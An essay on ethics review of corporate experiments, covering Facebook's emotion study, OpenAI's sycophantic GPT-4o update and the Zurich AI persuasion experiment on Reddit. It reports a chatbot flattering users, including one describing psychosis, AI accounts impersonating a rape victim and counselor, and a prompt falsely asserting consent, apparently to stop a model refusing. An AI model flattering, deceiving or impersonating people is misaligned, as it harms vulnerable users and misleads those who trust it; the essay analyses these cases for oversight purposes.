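The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, whose policy is to follow the Common Rule. Kramer and colleagues had written that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, agreed in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook or stop the researchers from using its data. But Verma called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal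 did not retract the paper.

A board might well have approved the study. The risk was arguably minimal, and telling people beforehand would have spoiled the result, so the study could plausibly have met the conditions for waiving consent. But a board could also have asked the researchers to exclude minors, lower the cap on how many posts Facebook could hide, and notify participants afterwards. The researchers could still have answered their question with these changes.

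OkCupid went further and lied to its users. It briefly told some pairs they were good matches when its algorithm had predicted the opposite, to compare the algorithm with the power of suggestion. Polonioli and colleagues cite a distinction between A/B tests, which change what users see, and "C/D experimentation", in which a company alters its code to deceive them. OkCupid's experiment belongs in the second category. Facebook's is harder to classify because it showed users nothing false but hid friends' posts without telling them.

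### Meyer's objection

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, wrote a short piece in *Nature* with five other ethicists in 2014 that mostly defended the Facebook experiment. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, then made a broader argument about why people object to such tests at all. An opinion article in the *New York Times*, written with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, illustrated it with a retirement plan. A chief executive worries that some employees are not saving enough and suspects that they would save more if the annual letter told them what colleagues of their age put aside. Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

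1. The executive may send everyone the usual letter without asking them.
2. The executive may also send everyone the new letter, on a hunch or for no reason at all.
3. Employees consent to neither, and nobody knows what either letter does to their savings.
4. If the executive instead sends each letter to half the staff at random, every employee gets a letter that would have been acceptable had everyone received it.
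5. Only the random test shows which letter works better. It is therefore no worse than either of the other choices, and usually better.

Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the habit of condemning only the test. This habit can do harm because intuition is often wrong. The education company Pearson drew public criticism for randomly giving students software with or without encouraging messages. In its test, students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had trusted its instincts instead, it might have given everyone the worse version and heard no complaints.

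Meyer also applies the argument to Facebook. Before the experiment, some academics thought friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives, and others thought gloomy posts made people gloomy too. Only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to settle the question. Meyer thinks it would have been irresponsible, on the face of it, for the company to ignore the evidence of possible harm and carry on as before.

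If this is right, a rule that requires review only for experiments perversely burdens companies that test their changes. They have to write a plan, wait for a board and perhaps tell their users afterwards, none of which is required if they launch the same change untested. Meyer and Chabris describe economists who wanted to run savings experiments inside companies. Some managers refused to tell employees about the experiment afterwards. When the economists' university boards insisted on it, the experiment did not go ahead, and the managers chose a policy by intuition and applied it to everyone.

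Grimmelmann worried that readers would take this as advice to avoid review boards. Meyer denied it, and has repeatedly supported both prior review and debriefing for research without consent. Meyer thinks the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought IRB review voluntarily and told the participants afterwards. Meyer objects to treating an experiment as more suspect than an untested launch, a position compatible with reviewing both.

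Meyer also limits the argument to low-risk tests meant to find out how a practice affects the people subject to it. It applies only when asking for consent would invalidate the results, not when asking would merely be inconvenient. For riskier products, Meyer favors trials on small groups before general release, as with new medicines. A/B tests of digital products are quick and cheap, so the products' makers have less excuse for skipping such trials.

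### Do people really object to the experiment itself?

Meyer and Chabris later tested whether the illusion exists. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read one version of a short story, in which a decision-maker gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or ran an experiment to compare the two. Participants then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

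In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wants to remind doctors of the safety steps that prevent deadly infections. They gave an average rating of 3.93 to printing the steps on the back of doctors' badges and 4.35 to putting up posters, but only 2.74 to assigning patients at random to one or the other. Clinicians at a large American health system responded similarly. In four of the experiments, the researchers sorted people's explanations of their ratings. Of those who had read about a test, 18% complained that the patients had not consented or been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had read about a policy for everyone, although patients had no more say in the policy.

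Outside medicine, the gap was generally smaller. The table shows the percentage of participants who found each decision inappropriate. The last column is the sum of the percentages for the two policies.

| Subject of the story | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment | A and B added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 | 24.3 |
| Self-driving car design | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
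| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 | 39.9 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 | 39.5 |

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) explained such figures without assuming that people dislike experiments. Suppose 30% of guests cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. If the host hands out a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert at random, 60% have reason to object, though none of them minds the randomness. In five of the seven rows above, the percentage objecting to the experiment is within about three points of the sum of the percentages objecting to each policy. This match is only suggestive, because the sum counts people who dislike both policies twice.

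To check their explanation, Dietvorst and colleagues simulated how the same person would have rated both policies. In these seven stories, the experiments then averaged 3.48 and people's less favored policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. It remained in the hospital story and in one about a doctor comparing two blood pressure drugs, but they thought those stories were unfair. For example, the hospital director knows of two life-saving reminders only in the experimental version, and gives each patient the benefit of just one.

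Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, addressed the statistical criticism by asking each of 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of the five stories, all except the one about the self-driving car, the experiment scored lower on average than people's less favored policy. Overall, 24% of participants called the experiment inappropriate while accepting both policies. But while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

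Nina Mazar and two colleagues published seven more studies in 2023, all set in medicine. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found the aversion to experiments again when they repeated one of the original studies exactly. They found no general aversion in the other six, which used different wording, more ways to respond and participants from several Western countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that Mazar's team had changed too much at once for anyone to tell which change mattered, and that some of its measures did show an aversion.

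A sizable minority seems to dislike some experiments simply because they are experiments, and the size of that minority seems to depend heavily on how the researcher describes the experiment. This doesn't tell us whether the minority is mistaken. The hospital director wants fewer infections and the doctor wants to treat patients well, so readers of those stories can assume that whoever runs the test will use the result for the patients' good. Facebook's users had no such assurance about how the company would use its results.

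### Where the objection fails

Meyer's argument works only if the company could properly give either version to everyone. OkCupid could not properly have told all its badly matched users that they suited each other, so the first two steps of the argument fail. Dietvorst and colleagues think this explains the anger at both companies, whose experiments included policies that people would have found objectionable on their own. Meyer accepts the principle. If Facebook tuned its feed to swing an election, the right response would be to stop it, not to test how well it worked or let it continue unstudied.

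One way to apply this is to ask whether the company would be willing to give each version to all its users and tell them what it was doing. For the Facebook experiment, the answer is mixed. The ordinary feed already left out many posts, under rules that users had never approved in detail. But some participants had up to a 90% chance of missing each of their friends' happier posts. It is hard to imagine Facebook announcing that as a feature, and probably no one would have encountered it outside an experiment.

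The argument also depends on the company's purpose in running the experiment. Ryan Calo, a law professor who has proposed review boards for experiments on consumers, replied to the op-ed that firms sometimes experiment "to extract rent", meaning to take more money from customers without giving them anything more. Meyer had excluded such tests, but users can't tell which kind they are in if the company doesn't disclose its purpose.

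Purpose matters because an experiment, unlike an untested launch, gives the company reliable knowledge of how to change people's behavior. In the retirement example, the employer uses that knowledge to help employees save. Another company might run an experiment to find out which customers will accept a higher price. The participants would all receive acceptable versions during the test, but they would help produce knowledge that the company could later use against them. An IRB that followed the Common Rule would have to disregard this later use.

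The argument is weakest when the company earns more from the version that is worse for users. If it chooses between the two versions at random, it will pick the worse one half the time. If it tests for earnings, it will pick the worse one nearly every time, so users end up worse off than they would with a random choice.

Polonioli and colleagues describe an imaginary social network that wants more advertising revenue and judges a new feed by how many likes it collects, a test that would not reveal whether the feed made people miserable. They conjecture that many "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, became established after A/B tests. Meyer answers that a responsible company must respond properly to its results, and must sometimes publish them if it decides to change nothing. That duty arises after the test, so a board that had reviewed only the test itself could not enforce it.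 The board would need to know in advance which result would lead the company to adopt which version.

Even these cases do not justify reviewing only experiments. A board with authority only over experiments could have stopped OkCupid from lying to a few users in an experiment, but not from lying to all of them as a policy.

### What users want to know

Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit. Respondents rated how important nine features of a study were in deciding how concerned to be about academic research on social media. Participants' awareness of the study came first, with 38.3% rating it extremely important. Only 21.2% said the same of the kind of data collected, and 11.2% of how long the collection lasted.

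In a later letter, *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, Straub wrote that nearly 40% of users "most value transparency". The survey does not quite support this. Respondents rated each feature separately, so they could call several extremely important, and about six in ten did not give awareness the top rating. The question was also about academics. People may expect less openness from a company, or they may want more because they trust it less.

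On average, the same respondents found four published experiments somewhat acceptable, including some in which researchers sent users private messages or replied publicly to their posts. Conservatives were less accepting than liberals, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Many people evidently want to know about an experiment but don't think every undisclosed experiment is wrong.

A review board needs to know whether people want to be told before a study or after it. Asking Facebook's users beforehand would have ruined the experiment, but telling them a week later could at most have embarrassed the researchers. Straub and colleagues treat consent before a study and disclosure after it as a single concern, so their figure doesn't show how many people would be satisfied with a debriefing.

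### Facebook's own review

Facebook did change its procedures. In October 2014 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced that a panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would review some research more closely before it began. This applied to studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, studies of deeply personal matters, such as emotions, and collaborations with academics.

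In *Research review at Facebook*, Jackman (2016) wrote that many outside experts had contributed to Facebook's review process and that the company hoped others could learn from it. In a longer article, Jackman and a colleague, Lauri Kanerva, describe the training employees receive and the steps in evaluating a proposal. They argue that no single model of review would suit every company.

The emotion experiment would have gone to this panel both because of its subject and because of its academic partners. But everyone on the panel worked for Facebook, so it lacked the outside member that the Common Rule requires. Meyer considers outsiders a strength of IRBs, since boards exist because researchers cannot judge their own projects impartially, "not because they're bad people but because they're people". The process also covered research, so it presumably would not have applied to a change to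 the feed that Facebook launched for everyone without studying it, which is the gap that Meyer's argument predicts.

Little is publicly known about what became of the panel after 2016, including whether it ever stopped a study. Few other companies seem to have followed Facebook's example. Polonioli and colleagues wrote in 2023 that companies occasionally review their A/B tests internally but rarely for ethics. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that LinkedIn had experimented on 20 million users over five years, varying how many close and distant contacts its "People You May Know" feature suggested. The users did not know about the experiment, and as Straub and colleagues point out, the changes could have affected their chances of finding a job.

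## Could a review board judge an A/B test of a chatbot's personality?

A review board could probably have improved the A/B test that OpenAI ran on ChatGPT's personality in the spring of 2025, but the Common Rule would not have given it the power to stop the release that followed. OpenAI tried a new version on a small number of users, found that they liked it, and gave it to everyone. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

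### How the update passed its checks

ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, to which OpenAI had made five major updates since May 2024. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

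OpenAI put each new version through four kinds of check, which it lists in this order:

1. **Offline evaluations.** Staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, chat performance and personality, without involving any users.
2. **Spot checks.** Experienced employees talked with the model at length to see whether its manner seemed right. The company calls these "vibe checks".
3. **Safety evaluations.** A bad result here could block a launch, but these tests mostly concerned malicious users. They also covered answers to questions about suicide and health.
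4. **A small A/B test.** OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The A/B test could not make up for this. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether it was an improvement, so a version that had learned to flatter users would do well in the test.

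Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

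OpenAI had started tracking return visits in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement firm to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the daily and weekly return rates had become an important yardstick. A company spokesperson defended them by saying that people return to useful products. That is often true, but people also return to products that flatter them, so a high return rate could reflect either.

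Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. OpenAI and the newspaper differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The newspaper also describes the team's check after the A/B test, while OpenAI lists spot checks before it. If the objection came before the test, a board reviewing the test could have heard it before any user tried HH.

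OpenAI then had to decide whether "the subjective flags of the expert testers" were reason enough to hold back a version with good scores. It launched the version, citing positive signals from users, and later wrote that this was the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd praise. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began fully reverting to the previous version, which took about a day.

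That previous version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. Any new candidate would therefore have been judged against GG. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so a board that treated the existing version as a safe baseline could have approved a new one that was equally bad. Meyer's complaint about untested launches also applies to GG.

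### The approval criteria, one at a time

Suppose that OpenAI had needed a board's approval for the A/B test, and that the board had applied the criteria of the Common Rule.

The board would have begun by asking whether OpenAI had minimized the risks through a sound design, including what it had done to find known faults before exposing users to them. Sycophancy was a known fault. A researcher had described the danger in 2021, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing it in GPT-4o for some time. A board with even one member who knew the field would probably have asked for a sycophancy test, which would have put no user at risk. It should also have objected to the measures OpenAI chose, since ratings and return visits could measure whether people liked HH but not whether it was good for them.

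Next, the board would have weighed the remaining risks against the benefits. The benefits were a model that might be better at science and coding, and knowledge of which version people preferred. For most participants the risk was silly praise, but for a few it was worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. A board might reasonably have called the test minimal risk for the typical participant, but it would have had no good way to decide how much weight to give the others. It would also have considered only the people in the test, not the 500 million who were using ChatGPT each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

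Random assignment seems to meet part of the criterion on equitable selection, because it spreads the burden of a test evenly. But the criterion also requires particular care over people who are open to undue influence, and OpenAI could not have reliably identified teenagers or people in crisis to keep them out of the test. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not plan to introduce age verification until December 2025.

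The OpenAI test differs most from Facebook's on consent, because asking people beforehand would not have spoiled the result. OpenAI could have told volunteers that they would get one of two versions without saying which, as drug trials do, and could easily have documented their consent. The company has since planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, which suggests that asking is practicable at least some of the time and weakens the case for waiving consent. OpenAI could still have argued that volunteers are keener on ChatGPT than other users, so a final comparison among ordinary users would need a waiver.

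Telling participants would also have had a practical advantage, because people who know they are trying a new version can complain about it. Users in an unannounced A/B test can only press thumbs-down, and OpenAI looked at the totals of those ratings. The public complained about HH within two days of its release.

The criterion on safety monitoring would have given the board its strongest grounds for refusing approval. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, so nobody would have noticed if participants were becoming delusional. In March, Altman and other company leaders had received several puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. OpenAI's study with MIT had also linked the heaviest use to worse outcomes. A board that knew about the emails or the study could have required the company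 to monitor participants for distress and stop the test if distress increased.

Such monitoring conflicts with the privacy criterion, because a person or a program has to read the conversations. A board could have accepted an automated search that reported only totals, except for the few conversations that seemed urgent, which people would review. The extra safeguards the rule requires for vulnerable participants could have used the same search. OpenAI now switches sensitive conversations to safer models, and a board could ask for anyone in the test who mentions suicide to be switched to one immediately.

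All these requests would have been sensible, but a real board might not have made them. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and could have shown the board good offline scores and completed safety checks. If management had described HH as a small improvement in tone, a single reviewer might have classed the test as minimal risk and approved it the same week. The decision would have depended largely on whether the board asked the Model Behavior team directly for its opinion.

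### Could the board have stopped the release?

A review board that had approved OpenAI's A/B test probably would have had no say over the launch that followed. The test was over when OpenAI decided to launch, and giving a product to everybody is not research under the Common Rule. The ban on overruling a board would not have applied to the launch either.

A board could have had some indirect influence by requiring OpenAI, as a condition of approving the test, to state in advance which results would lead it to launch and what would happen if the expert testers objected. That would have made it harder for the company to decide afterwards that good user ratings outweighed the objection. It would also have left a record; in July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking how the release had been approved and by whom.

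### Why a small test cannot detect a rare harm

Even a board with full authority over the launch would have had trouble learning from the A/B test whether HH was dangerous, because the worst harms are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, but random assignment accounts for that. People who were already ill should be equally common in both groups, so only a difference between the groups would count against the new version.

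Suppose a new persona raised the share from 0.07% to 0.10%. The standard formula for the number of users needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share showing signs with the old version (0.0007) and $p_2$ is the share with the new one (0.0010). The first $z$ value, 1.96, limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equal. The second, 0.84, gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The square of the sum of the two $z$ values is about 7.85.

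The square brackets contain the random variation to expect in each group, which comes to about 0.0017. The denominator is the difference squared, 0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009. Dividing 0.0017 by that and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 148,000 users in each group. Because the difference is squared, a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many users to detect.

With 10,000 users in each group, OpenAI would expect to see about 7 people with such signs in one group and 10 in the other. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, and the test would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the rise. The same test would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in daily return visits from 50% to 52%. A test of that size is therefore fairly good at finding out whether a persona brings people back, but nearly useless for finding out whether it causes more of them to show such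 signs.

The figure of 148,000 is also optimistic. OpenAI warns that its search for signs of illness has to tolerate false positives, and even an accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If half of the flagged users were false alarms unaffected by the persona, the flagged share would rise only from 0.07% to 0.085%, and OpenAI would need about 540,000 users in each group. The calculation also assumes that the harm shows up during the test, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people whose delusions lasted weeks or months, and OpenAI has admitted that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

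OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety document for a later model, acknowledges that bad replies in sensitive situations are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the results have "wide error bars".

Two groups of 148,000 make up about 0.06% of OpenAI's 500 million users. The company could have released HH to 1% of them, or 5 million people, and waited. Its main obstacle in April 2025 was that it was not counting signs of distress at all, so a larger test would have produced only a more precise estimate of how much people liked HH.

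### What a board could require instead

A larger test also exposes more people to the version suspected of causing harm. If the persona did raise the rate to 0.10%, a group of 148,000 would include about 44 people with signs of psychosis or mania who would not otherwise have shown them. A release to 500 million would add about 150,000 a week. A board would have to decide whether avoiding the larger number justified risking the smaller one, and it should first ask what OpenAI could learn without involving anyone.

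The best substitute is probably a set of deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI selects cases in which models are likely to fail, so failures are common and a modest number of conversations is enough to detect a difference. GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, gave acceptable replies in 88.3% of the mental health cases, compared with 94.4% for the previous version. By the same formula, detecting a gap of that size takes only about 330 conversations per model. But such tests can't show how often the failure would happen among real users.

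In July 2026 OpenAI described a method that comes closer to real use, "deployment simulation", in which a new model writes replies to the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and the company counts the bad ones per 100,000. When OpenAI tried it on a model already in use, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. An error that large could hide a rise from 0.07% to 0.10%, a factor of about 1.4, although comparing two simulations removes part of the error. OpenAI used the method to measure faults such as misreporting finished work, not distress in users. The user's messages also come from past conversations, so the simulation can't show whether a month of praise would make someone more deluded.

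A sensible board would ask the company to test the chatbot for sycophancy and in difficult conversations first, then try it with informed volunteers, and then release it in stages. At each stage the company would count signs of distress and bad replies, and it would agree beforehand on the number that would make it stop.

User satisfaction should count for little in that decision. OpenAI tested a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognize danger that builds up over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without it. An A/B test scored by preference could easily favor a slightly more charming version that lacked such a protection.

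### A study that a board did approve

Naveed and Fain (2026), two Duke University researchers, had a review board's approval for the experiment on sycophantic personas in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave one model four personas: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

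The researchers then recruited two groups of people online, paid them about $20 an hour, obtained their informed consent and assigned each person to a persona at random. One group of 200 people discussed content moderation on social media, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. The other, of 198, got feedback on two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbor. Naveed and Fain chose harmless topics so that the sycophantic personas would not influence anyone's views on more important ones, and they built the interface to block all others.

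Participants in the discussions gave the objective persona an average of 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, and rated it lower on satisfaction than the other three. Yet the personas did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, and the emails were about equally good. The study can't show whether people disliked being contradicted or just disliked the objective persona's manner, because the instructions changed both at once. Either way, a company that chose among these four by user ratings would have rejected the most accurate one. It also could not have identified the worst from the ratings, since those for the baseline and the two sycophantic personas did not differ significantly.

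The Duke study shows that a board can approve research on sycophancy, including a persona designed to be bad for people. But participants could not talk about relationships or spirituality, and the restricted choice of topics that made the study easy to approve also limits what anyone can learn from it. Sycophancy seems to vary widely by topic. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quoted in May 2026, 9% of conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot for personal guidance contained sycophantic replies, but the share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

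OpenAI's users could talk about anything. If a board had limited the HH test to plastics and headphones, the participants would have been safe, but OpenAI would have learned nothing about the conversations that went wrong. Routing sensitive conversations to an older model has the same drawback, unless the company keeps the routing in place after launch.

### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to spot checks, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, after working with more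 than 170 clinicians.

The figures since then are mostly encouraging. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports OpenAI's own measurements for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests, and in early measurements of real use they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. Some users still complain, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* compares such complaints with five tests by its reporter, and the results did not match the complaints.

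It is harder to judge whether the new checks can stop a launch. OpenAI publishes a safety document, called a system card, with many of its releases. The table shows some tests on which a new version did worse than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card, *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026). The scores are the share of acceptable replies in difficult cases and are comparable only within a row.

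| New version | Offline test | Before | After | Result among live users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 | Possibly worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | No increase in bad replies seen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, simulated users | 0.967 | 0.901 | No increase in bad replies seen |

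OpenAI launched all of them, and the declines do not prove that this was wrong. The cases are meant to be hard, some of the drops are small, and GPT-5.1 Instant scored far higher on mental health than the previous August's version of GPT-5, which scored 0.251. OpenAI may also have held back other versions, which would not appear in the cards for released models.

Still, the two self-harm results resemble the decision of April 2025. Each time, OpenAI went ahead after a live trial looked reassuring, even though a test designed to find problems had pointed to one. In March and again in August, it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. They may have disagreed because the live trials were too small to find anything, as the rare-harm calculation suggests. OpenAI did not publish the trials' size or margin of error alongside either result, so outsiders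 can't tell, but a board could have asked for both numbers before launch.

### Do internal gates make a board unnecessary?

OpenAI has a reasonable case that its internal review is enough. Its own testers noticed that something was wrong with HH without the help of lawyers, outside members or a federal regulation, but they lacked the authority to stop it. If a tester's objection can now block a launch, the company has fixed the fault that mattered, using people who know the model far better than a committee of volunteers would. They can also keep up with the work. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August, and each update can involve many candidates. A board that took a month over each test would either delay repairs or approve them without reading them.

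Outside reviewers could also make the product worse by being too cautious. According to Data Phoenix, GPT-5.2 told people to take a breath and that they were not broken, and this tone reportedly led some of them to cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI reduced it in GPT-5.3 Instant, the version that then scored lower on self-harm. A board that hears only about harm would tend to prefer a chatbot like GPT-5.2, even though the interests of users who want an answer about their tax return also matter.

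The weakness of the case is that OpenAI makes the promise, judges whether it has kept it, and profits if it relaxes the promise. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes, and a follow-up (Georgetown Law, 2025) proposed audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure. None of the three system cards gives a separate score for sycophancy, the fault that led to the new checks.

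Commercial pressure has not eased since the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. An employee who wanted to block a popular new persona that autumn would have had to persuade managers trying to meet that goal.

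## Could a review board judge experiments in persuasion?

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich raised some of the main objections to a secret persuasion experiment on Reddit a year before the public learned of the experiment. The committee could only give advice, and the researchers did not follow it. Other teams have studied AI persuasion on far more people, with the participants' consent and the approval of several boards. Boards therefore seem able to judge such experiments, but the Common Rule tells them not to consider what others may later do with the results, which is part of the danger.

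### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the author's mind, the author awards it a "delta", which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Its anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how the software assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions:

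- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalized.** Another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from the author's last 100 posts and comments, and the models used this profile to write the reply.
- **Community aligned.** The researchers used a model that they had trained further on past comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the software produced 16 drafts, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posing as an ordinary user then posted the winning draft, usually after about 15 minutes. The team replied to 1,061 posts, dropped those that were later deleted, and kept 478 for analysis. Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for replies by people.

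The gap between AI and people is large, but the comparison is biased in the AI's favor. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who quickly wrote one sentence, while each AI reply was the best of 16. More than half the posts in the study were also deleted, and authors who delete a post may differ from those who leave it up.

The comparison between personalized and generic replies is weaker still. If the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 160 posts, and the gap of 1.2 percentage points is about two deltas. By the formula used above for rare harms, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to about 30%, but little chance of detecting a much smaller one. The team profiled strangers by ethnicity and politics for a comparison that was unlikely to show anything unless profiling worked extremely well. A board that required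 a sound design could have objected for that reason alone.

Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions to the profiling model, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers have not explained this sentence, but it may have been there to keep the model from refusing. Anyone who read the instructions beforehand would have noticed it, which is a good reason for a board to ask for the prompts as well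 as the study plan.

### Good advice without authority

The project went to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, it consisted of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate, one of which would use AI in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

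The researchers could not have run the experiment as designed if they had followed the last piece of advice, because r/ChangeMyView did not allow undisclosed AI comments. But a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding". In their summary, the researchers say only that the ethics committee approved the study.

The researchers also changed the plan after the committee saw it. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that nobody sought its approval to switch to replies based on personal profiles. Under the Common Rule, the researchers would have had to submit such a change to the board.

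The university's responsibility for the experiment was also in question. The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time. Yet the faculty's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, which is hard to reconcile with having no responsibility for the project. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. A board that gets its authority from an employer can lose it when a researcher changes jobs, even if its opinions are binding.

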